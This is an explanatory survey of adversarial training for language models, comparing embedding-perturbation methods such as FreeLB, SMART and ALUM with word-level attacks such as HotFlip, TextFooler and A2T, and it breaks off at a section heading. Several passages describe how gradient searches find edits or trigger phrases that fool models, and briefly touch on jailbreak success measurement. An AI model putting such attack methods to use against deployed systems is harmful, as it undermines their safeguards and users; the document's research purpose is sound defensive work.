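# Adversarial training for language models: how the methods differ and whether their findings carry over

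## How adversarial training works and where methods differ

Adversarial training trains a machine learning model on inputs that a search procedure has altered to make the model fail. Training adjusts the model to handle those inputs, and the search then repeats on the updated model. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to see can change the model's prediction. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) extended it to text.

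Like image classifiers, language models can be fooled by adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) cites a classifier built on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, whose accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 95.6% to 6.8% under attack. Developers now also apply adversarial training to chat models to protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that draw out content the model should refuse) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads).

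The term "adversarial training" covers many procedures, and study results differ on how much robustness they provide and what drawbacks they have. Most of the differences come from a few design choices.

### Tokens, embeddings, loss and gradient

Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a row of numbers from a table that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. In the film-review classifier that Miyato and colleagues trained, each embedding had 256 numbers.

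The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. An entry of 3 means that a tiny increase in that number raises the loss by about three times as much as the increase. Ordinary training computes the gradient for the model's parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attack keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient for the input, and changes the input to raise the loss.

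### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combined these two movements in one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of l(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with δ inside the perturbation budget ε

Here x is the input, y its correct label, f the model, θ the model's parameters, l the loss, δ the perturbation and E the average over the data. The objective is to find the parameters that minimize the average loss, where each example's loss is the highest that any allowed perturbation can produce. The inner "max" is an attack on the current model, and the outer "min" is training.

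The formula guarantees that no allowed perturbation can fool the model if the loss is small for all of them. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses whatever perturbation a search finds. The guarantee also covers only the perturbations that the designer chose to allow. For images, Mądry and colleagues allowed a small change to every pixel. The right set for text is much less obvious, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount as a pixel can.

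### One gradient step by hand

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the embedding of "good" is (1.0, 0.5), and the gradient of the loss there is (3, 4). The budget is 0.1.

If the budget limits the perturbation's length (its L2 norm), the best step points along the gradient. The gradient (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying by the budget of 0.1 gives the perturbation (0.06, 0.08). The estimated rise in the loss is 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5.

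If the budget instead limits each number separately (the L∞ norm), the best step moves every number by the full 0.1, up or down according to the sign of its slope. The perturbation is (0.1, 0.1) and the estimated rise is 0.7. The rise is larger because the step is longer, with an L2 length of 0.14. This difference in length grows with the size of the embedding. With 256 numbers, the step has an L2 length of 1.6, so an ε of 0.1 can allow sixteen times as much movement in a study that uses the L∞ norm as in one that uses the L2 norm.

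Miyato and colleagues rescaled their embeddings to a standard size, because a model could otherwise learn embeddings so large that a perturbation of fixed size would have little effect.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Suppose the gradient at the new point is (5, 0). A further L2 step of 0.05 brings the total perturbation to (0.11, 0.08), whose length of 0.136 exceeds the limit of 0.1. PGD therefore scales it back to length 0.1, at about (0.081, 0.059), and continues from there. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search 100,000 times from random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that uses only gradients and stays within the same allowed set. Their evidence came from image classifiers.

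None of these perturbations produces a word. The L2 step moves "good" to (1.06, 0.58) and the sign step moves it to (1.1, 0.6), but the embedding table has no row at either point. If the nearest other word, "fine", sits at (1.3, 0.9), it is 0.5 away from "good" in exactly the direction of the gradient, and the L2 step covers only a fifth of that distance. Rounding to the nearest row gives "good" again and undoes the attack. Larger models have the same problem. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that the distance from an adversarial vector to the nearest real tokens is often greater than the attack can tolerate.

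### Four choices that separate the methods

Adversarial training can perturb either the text itself (its characters, words or sentences) or its embeddings. An attacker could type the edits to the text. Shifts in the embeddings cover directions that no available word reaches, so an attacker who can only submit text cannot make them directly. For this reason, Miyato and colleagues presented their embedding-based method as a regulariser, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, and not as a defence.

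Methods also differ in how they search for a perturbation. Those that work on embeddings usually take one or more gradient steps. Those that work on text try substitutions from a list of candidate words and keep the ones that hurt the model most. Some methods don't search and instead alter the text by a fixed recipe. Searching makes a difference. When Miyato and colleagues replaced their perturbations with random noise of the same size, every adversarial variant beat every random one on film reviews. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so moving along it barely changes the loss.

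Methods also differ in their choice of loss. The formula above compares the model's prediction on the perturbed input with the correct label y. Virtual adversarial training instead compares that prediction with the model's prediction on the clean input, so the term becomes l(f(x + δ; θ), f(x; θ)) and needs no label. Suppose the model wrongly gives a positive review a 30% chance of being positive. The labelled loss pushes the prediction on the perturbed review up towards 100%, while the virtual loss holds it near 30% and leaves the correction to the ordinary loss on the clean text. The search for a perturbation in virtual adversarial training also has to start from a small random shift, because at zero perturbation the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

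Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared the two losses directly in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*. They trained BERT on embedding perturbations using the same PGD procedure, once with a labelled loss (PGD-AT) and once with a label-free loss (local distribution smoothness, or LDS). On IMDB film reviews, the A2T attack, which swaps words for synonyms, succeeded 43.0% of the time against PGD-AT and 56.9% against LDS. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the weakness of LDS to noisy labels. Liu and colleagues, who built their ALUM algorithm on the label-free virtual loss, found it superior, especially where labels may be noisy. The two teams used different tasks and budgets, so neither result settles which loss is better in the other's setting.

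Finally, the designer decides whether to repeat the search as the model changes. Miyato and colleagues computed a new perturbation against the current parameters at every training step. Data augmentation creates its altered texts once, before training starts. In back-translation, for example, a program translates a text into another language and back to get a paraphrase. Reusing a fixed set takes little compute, but the set is not updated to include inputs on which the model still fails after it learns to handle the original examples.

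The usual names for these methods each describe a different choice. "PGD" refers to the search, "embedding" to the space, "virtual" to the loss and "augmentation" mostly to when the examples are made. One method can therefore have several of these names. LDS, for example, perturbs embeddings, searches with PGD and uses a virtual loss. Searches called "PGD" also differ from each other. Altinisik and colleagues took three steps, while Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, took one step from a random start.

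The term "augmentation" causes the most confusion, because a claim that "augmentation improves robustness" can refer to quite different experiments. Altinisik and colleagues use it for paraphrases made without any attack. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tests "adversarial data augmentation", which runs a known attack before training and adds the results to the training set. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) classifies even some methods that perturb word embeddings as data augmentation.

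The table below sorts seven methods by the four choices. HotFlip, in the last row, is an attack that uses the gradient to choose which token to replace and its replacement.

| Method | What it changes | Search | Loss on the changed input | Repeated during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Miyato and colleagues) | Embeddings | One gradient step | Error against the label | Yes |
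| Virtual adversarial training (Miyato and colleagues) | Embeddings | One gradient step from a random start | Shift in the model's own prediction | Yes |
| PGD-AT (Altinisik and colleagues) | Embeddings | Three PGD steps | Error against the label | Yes |
| LDS (Altinisik and colleagues) | Embeddings | Three PGD steps | Shift in the model's own prediction | Yes |
| A2T training (Altinisik and colleagues) | Words | Gradient picks the word, then a synonym replaces it | Error against the label | Yes |
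| Back-translation (Altinisik and colleagues) | Whole text | None | Error against the label | No |
| HotFlip training (Tamber and colleagues) | Tokens | One gradient-guided step | Penalty if the altered text outscores the original | Yes |

### Three measures of success

Most studies of text classifiers report one or more of three measures, which Li and colleagues define. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that make the model fail.

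Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy while making a model more vulnerable to one attack and less vulnerable to another. In IMDB experiments by Altinisik and colleagues, PGD-AT raised clean accuracy from 93.49% to 93.80%. It also raised the success rate of TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with near-synonyms, from 80.6% to 94.7%, but lowered the success rate of another attack, A2T, from 59.5% to 43.0%.

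The two robustness measures can also disagree with each other. If an attack skips texts that the model already gets wrong, then:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

A model with low clean accuracy can therefore have a low attack success rate, because there are fewer correct answers to overturn. An extreme example is a classifier that labels every review positive. No attack changes its answer, so the attack success rate is zero, and its accuracy under attack is 50% on a balanced test set. A useful classifier with 95% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate has a lower accuracy under attack, at 47.5%.

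Li and colleagues' results on news articles under TextFooler show a milder case. Adversarial data augmentation kept 38.6% accuracy under attack, against 37.9% for RanMASK, a defence that averages predictions over many randomly masked copies of a text. But RanMASK did slightly better on attack success rate, at 58.7% against 58.9% for augmentation. The order flips because augmentation had higher clean accuracy, 94.4% against 91.7%. The gaps on both attack measures are well within sampling error for 1,000 test texts, so the example shows how the measures can disagree but gives little evidence about which defence is better.

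Attack success rate also depends on how many edits the attacker can try. Tamber and colleagues allowed each attack up to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidates per round. HotFlip succeeded against their search model 100% of the time, both before and after a combination of adversarial training methods. The training still raised the average number of edits needed from 16.2 to 24.2, but this improvement didn't change the success rate. With fewer rounds or candidates, the same models would have looked much safer.

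For chat models, the number of tries can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 tries at each harmful request, while the other had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chat experiments also need a judge, usually another model, to decide what counts as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues show that two systems with the same true success rate of 50% can appear to have rates of 46% and 60%, even when the judge is 80% accurate on both.

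### Carrying a finding from one method to another

Better measurement would resolve some of the disagreements, but robustness to one kind of attack may still not extend to another. Tamber and colleagues tested this on models that score texts, including rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. They trained copies of the same reranker against different attacks. Training on simple typos and word swaps cut the success rate of such edits from 94.2% to 75.6%, but the success rate of inserting an unrelated sentence rose slightly, from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training on inserted text cut the success rate of sentence insertion to 0.2%, but HotFlip's success rate rose from 97.9% to 100%.

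Training on inserted text also made word and character edits harder in reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. It did so more than PGD training on embeddings. In another kind of model, the same method did not carry over to other attacks.

Chat developers rely on a similar transfer when they train on shifted embeddings to stop jailbreaks written in ordinary tokens, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) examines why this helps. It is also unclear when findings about one method's accuracy and compute hold for other methods, because they too come from particular combinations of space, search, loss and schedule.

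## The case for perturbing embeddings

Training on perturbed embeddings became popular because it made language models more accurate on ordinary text. It needs no list of synonyms, and one version needs no labels. Its supporters also claim that it makes models more robust. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers extended it from a small film-review classifier to the pre-training of BERT. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns from unlabelled text, before developers fine-tune it (train it further) on a particular task.

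### The first results on text

Miyato and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, to classify film reviews. They trained it on 25,000 labelled IMDB reviews, and their virtual adversarial version also used 50,000 unlabelled ones.

The classifier's error rate was 7.39% without perturbations, 6.21% with adversarial training and 5.91% with virtual adversarial training. Random noise gave 7.20% on the labelled reviews and 6.78% with the unlabelled reviews included. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) repeated the comparison with new code and found a similar pattern, with error rates of 6.12% and 5.69% for the two adversarial methods and 6.74% and 6.44% for noise.

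These results show that the search helps, but they don't show that the label-free loss is better than the labelled one, because the label-free version had three times as many reviews to learn from. Both versions learned from the same data on DBpedia, where the task is to sort Wikipedia articles by topic. The error rates were 0.79% with the labelled loss and 0.76% with the label-free one, a difference of about 20 articles in a test set of 70,000.

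Miyato and colleagues also looked at how training had changed the embeddings. In the ordinary model, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good". The two words fit into the same sentences, so a model trained to predict words gives them similar embeddings. This is a problem for a review classifier because a small shift from "good" towards "bad" reverses the meaning of a review. "Bad" dropped to 19th-closest after adversarial training and to 21st after virtual adversarial training.

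### The two losses on one example

Virtual adversarial training usually measures the change in the model's prediction with the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. For each label, it multiplies the first probability by the logarithm of the first divided by the second, then adds the results.

Suppose a classifier gives a clean review a 90% chance of being positive and a 10% chance of being negative, written (0.9, 0.1). A perturbation moves the prediction to (0.7, 0.3). The KL divergence is:

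0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.3) = 0.226 − 0.110 = 0.116

This calculation doesn't use the label, so the penalty is 0.116 whichever label the review has. The labelled loss depends only on the probability of the labelled class, so it is −ln 0.7 = 0.357 if the label is "positive" and −ln 0.3 = 1.204 if it is "negative".

Now suppose the review is positive but an annotator marked it negative by mistake. The labelled loss on the perturbed review is more than three times as large as it would be with the correct label, and training pushes the prediction towards the wrong answer. The inner search also goes in the wrong direction, because the perturbation that most reduces the probability of "negative" makes the review look more positive. With the label-free loss, the mistake doesn't affect the search or the penalty, but it still affects training through the ordinary loss on the clean review,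 which both methods keep.

The label-free loss rewards stable predictions even when they are wrong, so a model that gives the same answer to every input has a penalty of zero. Miyato and colleagues tested both adversarial losses on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short snippets from film reviews, with 9,596 labelled snippets and 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon reviews for training. Virtual adversarial training raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%, while labelled adversarial training lowered it to 16.8%. The researchers suspect that the penalty on the unlabelled reviews overwhelmed the ordinary loss, making predictions more stable but less accurate. Using both adversarial losses together gave the lowest error rate, 16.6%.

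### Why the search starts away from zero

The label-free search needs its small random start because the KL divergence has its minimum value of zero at the clean input, so its gradient there is also zero.

In the same example, the KL divergence is nearly flat around its minimum. It is about 0.0005 if a perturbation lowers the positive prediction from 0.90 to 0.89, and about 0.0020 if the prediction falls to 0.88. Doubling the change nearly quadruples the divergence, as it would at the bottom of the curve y = x². The labelled loss for a positive review rises by 0.011 and 0.022 for the same two changes, almost in proportion to their size.

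*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) shows how to search from such a point. For a small perturbation δ, the divergence is approximately ½ δᵀHδ, where H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the divergence curves in each direction. The most harmful small perturbation points in the direction of sharpest curvature. To find it, the search takes a tiny random step and computes the gradient there, which is approximately H multiplied by the step. Multiplying by H stretches the step most in the direction of sharpest curvature.

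For example, suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the random step is equally large in both. The gradient is then ten times as large in the first direction as in the second, so it lies within 6 degrees of the direction of greatest curvature after a single calculation. If the two curvatures were almost equal, the search would need more steps. In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the error rate was 14.18% with one step, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues warn that one step may not be enough for other data and models.

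### FreeLB and SMART

By 2019 most researchers had moved from LSTMs to large pre-trained models such as BERT. Two methods used embedding perturbations to fine-tune these models, but they made opposite choices about the loss.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) used the labelled loss and several PGD steps. Ordinary PGD training updates the model using only the last perturbation. But software that is computing the gradient for the embeddings can also compute the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra work. FreeLB averages the parameter gradients from all the steps and updates the model once. The model learns from several perturbations of different sizes, as if each batch of training texts were several times larger.

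Zhu and colleagues made two further changes. They removed the 2016 method's rescaling of embeddings, and they kept the dropout pattern fixed throughout each search. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so each step of the search would otherwise attack a slightly different network. Fixing the pattern raised FreeLB's accuracy on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 87.1% to 88.1%.

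FreeLB raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised the score of RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pre-trained on more than ten times as much text, from 88.5 to 88.8.

Zhu and colleagues measured robustness in the embedding space by running a 2,000-step PGD search around each test example and recording the largest rise in loss. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the median rise was 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.0128 after PGD training and 0.00014 after FreeLB. FreeLB also had the smallest rise on the other two tasks. These results agree with the models' accuracy on only two of the three tasks, although Zhu and colleagues describe them as consistent. On the third, MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, the ordinary model scored 91.67 and the FreeLB model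 91.17.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, wanted to stop large models from overfitting small datasets during fine-tuning. They returned to the label-free loss, summed the KL divergence in both directions (0.116 + 0.154 = 0.270 for the worked example above), and used a single gradient step. They added a second penalty, the Bregman proximal term, which limits how much the model's predictions can change from one update to the next.

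SMART raised BERT's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, a large test of whether a model can tell if one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. On RTE, which has only 2,500 training examples, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2%. With RoBERTa, SMART beat FreeLB's published results on six of eight GLUE tasks.

Jiang and colleagues then removed each penalty in turn to see how much it contributed. On MNLI, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 84.8% without the adversarial penalty and to 85.4% without the proximal term, so the adversarial penalty accounted for most of the gain. On RTE, however, accuracy was still 70.8% without the adversarial penalty, so the proximal term alone could produce nearly all of the 7.7-point improvement. That improvement, the most striking in the SMART results, is therefore weak evidence for adversarial training.

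Jiang and colleagues also sorted MNLI examples by how much five human annotators agreed on the label. SMART's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa was largest where the annotators disagreed most. This fits the argument that a label-free loss helps when labels are unreliable, but testing that argument would also require a comparison with adversarial training that uses labels.

### ALUM step by step

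Liu and colleagues designed ALUM to work in pre-training as well as fine-tuning. They kept SMART's label-free approach and removed the proximal term, which added to the training time. In its place they used a simple schedule, with ordinary training first and adversarial training afterwards. The objective is:

min over θ of E[ l(f(x; θ), y) + α max over δ of l(f(x + δ; θ), f(x; θ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean text. The second is the largest change in the prediction that a small perturbation δ can cause, and α sets how much this change counts. For each batch of text, the algorithm does the following:

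1. It draws a tiny random perturbation δ for the embeddings.
2. It runs the model on the clean embeddings x and on the perturbed embeddings x + δ, and measures how far the two predictions differ.
3. It computes the gradient of this difference with respect to δ, and moves δ a short way along the gradient.
4. It cuts back any number in δ that exceeds the budget, which is only 0.00001 per number.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 up to K times. Liu and colleagues set K = 1 to save time, so the search takes one step.
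6. It computes the gradient of the full objective with respect to the model's parameters, using the perturbation it has found.
7. It updates the parameters to lower the objective, and moves on to the next batch.

Liu and colleagues set α to 1 for fine-tuning and 10 for pre-training. In the worked example with a positive label, the ordinary loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and the penalty is 0.116. With α = 1, the two terms are about equal and total 0.222. With α = 10, the total is 1.27, and the penalty makes up more than nine-tenths of it.

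The value is higher because BERT's pre-training labels are noisy even when nobody has made an error. During pre-training, the model predicts words that have been hidden from a text. If the hidden word in "The film was ___ enjoyable" is "very", the ordinary loss treats "really" as a mistake, although it fits just as well. A labelled adversarial loss would penalise "really" again on the perturbed text, while ALUM's penalty only requires the model to keep the probabilities it gave "very" and "really" on the clean text.

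Liu and colleagues say the benefit of a large α in pre-training confirms that the label-free loss is better. But their main results don't include a version of ALUM with the labelled loss, so a reader can't tell how large the advantage was.

The schedule probably helps the label-free loss too, because a model's predictions early in pre-training are close to guesses, and keeping guesses stable has little value. In a related argument, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues justify replacing the true label with the model's prediction on the grounds that the two should be close once the model has learned from many labelled examples.

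### What ALUM achieved

The main experiment compared three BERT models that Liu and colleagues pre-trained on Wikipedia. The standard model had 1 million ordinary training steps. The ALUM model also had 1 million steps, but the last 500,000 were adversarial. Since adversarial steps take longer, Liu and colleagues trained a third model for 1.6 million ordinary steps as a control. They then fine-tuned all three in the same way, without adversarial training, so any differences came from pre-training.

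They tested the models on ordinary datasets and on datasets that other researchers had made deliberately hard. MNLI has one test set with the same genres as the training data and another with new genres. In SQuAD, a model answers questions about a passage, and version 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. Adversarial SQuAD adds distracting sentences to the passages, using two procedures called AddSent and AddOneSent. For ANLI, people wrote sentence pairs to fool existing models over three rounds of increasing difficulty. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. The SQuAD scores below are F1, which measures how well the words in the model's answer match those in the correct one. The other scores are accuracy.

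| Test | Standard BERT | BERT trained for longer | BERT with ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, familiar genres | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| MNLI, new genres | 84.4 | 84.8 | 86.1 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| ANLI | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, AddSent | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, AddOneSent | 64.8 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| HellaSwag | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 |

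ALUM had the highest score on every test. The control shows that longer ordinary training accounts for 1.1 points of ALUM's 2.3-point gain on SQuAD 1.1, but only 0.8 points of its 4.5-point gain on HellaSwag. ALUM also beat the standard model by 0.8 to 2.3 points on three tests of finding biomedical terms in text, although its pre-training text came from Wikipedia.

Liu and colleagues next continued pre-training RoBERTa for 100,000 steps. Ordinary training no longer helped the large model, whose accuracy went from 90.2% to 90.3% on MNLI and from 96.4% to 96.3% on SST-2, a test of sentiment in film reviews. With ALUM, the scores rose to 90.9% and 96.6%. But the score on question pairs from Quora stayed at 92.2, and the score on STS-B, a test of sentence similarity, fell from 92.4 to 92.1.

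RoBERTa with ALUM beat ordinary RoBERTa on the hard datasets, scoring 57.0% against 49.7% on ANLI and 85.6% against 85.2% on HellaSwag. For Adversarial SQuAD, Liu and colleagues report gains of 3.4 and 2.1 F1 points. Their table seems to swap the F1 and exact-match columns for RoBERTa, since it lists exact-match scores above F1 scores, which is impossible. With the columns switched back, the F1 gains are 3.2 and 2.1.

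The 7.3-point gain on ANLI has no matching control, although it looks like the strongest result. Liu and colleagues took the figure for ordinary RoBERTa from the paper that introduced ANLI, and they don't report an ANLI score for the RoBERTa model they trained for longer without perturbations. In the BERT experiment, which had such a control, ALUM's advantage on ANLI was 2.3 points. Jiang and colleagues had also reached 57.1% on ANLI by using SMART to fine-tune RoBERTa, without adversarial pre-training.

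The two stages seem to complement each other. When Liu and colleagues combined ALUM pre-training with SMART fine-tuning, accuracy on the ANLI development set rose by a further 1.1 points. On SNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, test accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4%.

### The argument for embedding perturbations

Supporters of these methods note that adversarial training usually makes image classifiers more robust but less accurate on ordinary pictures, while in language models both accuracy and robustness seemed to improve. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on unlabelled text may allow both to improve, since most work on the conflict between them had studied training with labels. They also suggest that perturbed embeddings may stay closer to realistic inputs than perturbed pixels do.

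Perturbing embeddings is also more practical than editing text. To train on altered text, a developer has to know that each edit leaves the correct label unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is hard to guarantee without human checks, because a word's meaning depends on its context. "Cool" can replace "good" in a review of a film but not in a review of a heater. A small shift in the embeddings avoids this problem because it produces no new sentence to check. It also works in any language or subject without a list of synonyms, and the label-free version can use the huge amounts of unlabelled text available.

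Zhu and colleagues go further and call their embedding attack "strictly stronger" than an attack on text, because it can make changes that no choice of words can produce. The attack can move an embedding in more directions, but replacing one word with another can move it much further than the attack's budget allows, as in the earlier example with "good" and "fine". A model could therefore resist every perturbation within the budget and still change its answer when someone swaps the words.

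### Hard datasets and active attackers

There is strong evidence that perturbing embeddings improves accuracy. Four research teams found gains with different models, and the BERT experiment shows that ALUM's gains were larger than those from longer training. Whether it also improves robustness depends on what robustness means. Liu and colleagues measured it as accuracy on ANLI, Adversarial SQuAD and HellaSwag, which are fixed sets of questions. A model that is better at language in general would also do better on them.

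ALUM reduced errors by about the same proportion on the hard datasets as on the ordinary ones, which is what a general improvement in the model would produce. Compared with the longer-trained control, it reduced the shortfall from a perfect F1 score by 12% on ordinary SQuAD 1.1 (from 10.4 points to 9.2) and by 10% on AddSent (from 43.8 to 39.6). It reduced errors by 5% and 9% on the two MNLI test sets, by 4% on ANLI and by 6% on HellaSwag. Scores rose by more points on some of the hard datasets than on the ordinary ones, but the hard datasets also had more room for improvement, so the larger rises don't by themselves show a special gain in robustness.

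Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler to search for failures in the particular model it is attacking. If training removes one weakness, TextFooler can search for another. A dataset that people wrote to fool an older model can't adapt to a new one, because its questions are fixed.

A model can score well on a fixed test and still fail on most texts under attack. Suppose every text has 20 acceptable rewordings, and the model fails on each one 10% of the time, independently of the others. A fixed test with one rewording per text gives an accuracy of 90%. An attacker who can try all 20 will find a failure in 88% of texts, so accuracy under attack is 12%. If better training halves the failure rate to 5%, accuracy rises to 95% on the fixed test and to 36% under attack, so the attacker still succeeds against most texts.

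Liu and colleagues motivate their work with BERT's collapse on Yelp reviews altered by TextFooler. They show that ALUM improves accuracy on difficult questions, but they don't test a model trained with ALUM against TextFooler or any similar attack, so their experiments don't show whether ALUM would have prevented the collapse.

*InfoBERT* (2020) used FreeLB and SMART as baselines in tests with adversarial datasets and attacks, and reports that FreeLB improved robustness by a large margin. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) collected examples that had fooled models based on BERT and RoBERTa, and used them to test other models. FreeLB and SMART were particularly helpful for RoBERTa, but leading models of the time remained vulnerable. This benchmark is closer to a real attack than HellaSwag is because its examples came from attack searches, but it is a fixed set, so it measures resistance to attacks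 developed against other models.

Training on perturbed embeddings has had mixed results against attacks that search for inputs that fool the trained model. In the IMDB experiments by Altinisik and colleagues, it helped against A2T but not against TextFooler. Li and colleagues widened FreeLB's search in a variant called FreeLB++ and tested it against attacks of this kind.

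## The case for searching over real words

Supporters of discrete search, which looks for harmful changes to actual words, argue that a model should train on the kind of input an attacker can send. These changes are hard to find. A gradient step moves every embedding at once, but a search over words has to choose which words to replace and with what, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

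### How many altered texts there are

Suppose a text has N words and each word has M possible substitutes. Each position then has M + 1 options, because the original word can also stay. Excluding the unchanged text, this gives (M + 1)^N − 1 altered texts, as Yoo and Qi (2021) note in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. With 20 words and 8 substitutes each, that is 9^20 − 1, or about 1.2 × 10^19. A computer testing a million texts a second would need about 385,000 years to try them all.

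Film reviews are much longer than 20 words. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed at most eight substitutes per word and removed those that made a text implausible. The median IMDB review still had 10^31 possible altered versions, and one had 10^271.

Many attacks limit the share of words they change. If an attack can change at most two of the 20 words, the number of altered versions falls to 12,320. But a 200-word review with up to 20 changes still has more than 10^45.

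These totals matter because the effect of each swap depends on the other words in the sentence. If it didn't, an attack could test the 160 single swaps in the 20-word sentence and keep the most harmful one at each position. A greedy search, which always takes the most harmful next step, can miss the most harmful combination. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) illustrates this with a film review. One swap lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.60 and another to 0.65. A greedy search takes the first, but the texts that fool the model can only be reached through the second. The paper's own method, best-first search, keeps a list of the options it has passed over and returns to them when the current path stops looking promising.

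### HotFlip

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effect of every possible token swap from a single gradient. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's entry and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Replacing token a with token b subtracts 1 from a's entry and adds 1 to b's, so the estimated rise in the loss is the slope for b minus the slope for a.

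The estimated rise is the gradient multiplied by the difference between the two tokens' embeddings. In the earlier example, "good" was at (1.0, 0.5), "fine" was at (1.3, 0.9) and the gradient was (3, 4). The estimated rise from replacing "good" with "fine" is 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5. If "great" is at (0.8, 1.1), its estimated rise is 3 × (−0.2) + 4 × 0.6 = 1.8, so HotFlip ranks "fine" higher.

One forward and one backward pass through the model give these estimates for every token at every position. Testing the swaps directly would take one forward pass each, or 13,800 passes for a single edit to a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70. To make several edits, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the few most promising altered texts at each stage and extends each one.

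The estimate assumes that the slopes stay the same all the way to the new token, which may be far from the original. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* that the method therefore often misses the worst substitution.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier that read news articles character by character. For adversarial training, they flipped 20% of the characters in each training text. They compared this with random flips and with the embedding perturbations of Miyato and colleagues, which they adapted to characters. HotFlip then attacked each classifier:

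| Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.2% |
| Random character flips | 95.6% |
| Perturbed character embeddings | 87.4% |
| HotFlip flips | 69.3% |

The result supports training on real edits, although the test favoured HotFlip training because both used the same type of edit. The attack still succeeded on more than two-thirds of texts, partly because the test used a beam search while training used a faster, weaker search.

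Character flips rarely change what a text means to a reader. When Ebrahimi and colleagues asked people to classify news articles, median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered versions. Replacing a whole word is more likely to change the meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" reverses the review, so a classifier should change its answer.

For a word-level attack on film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required each replacement word to have a similar embedding to the original and the same part of speech. They also ruled out changes to very common words such as "the", and swaps between forms of the same word. With these rules, the attack fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. In one review, the attack replaced "good" with "terrific" in a sentence that called "Enigma" a good name for an obtuse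 film. The more positive word made the classifier misclassify a negative review.

Later attacks built on the same idea. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) describes a 2019 survey example in which a HotFlip-style search found trigger phrases that caused errors in sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. Similar searches are now used to find prompts that make chat models misbehave.

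### A2T step by step

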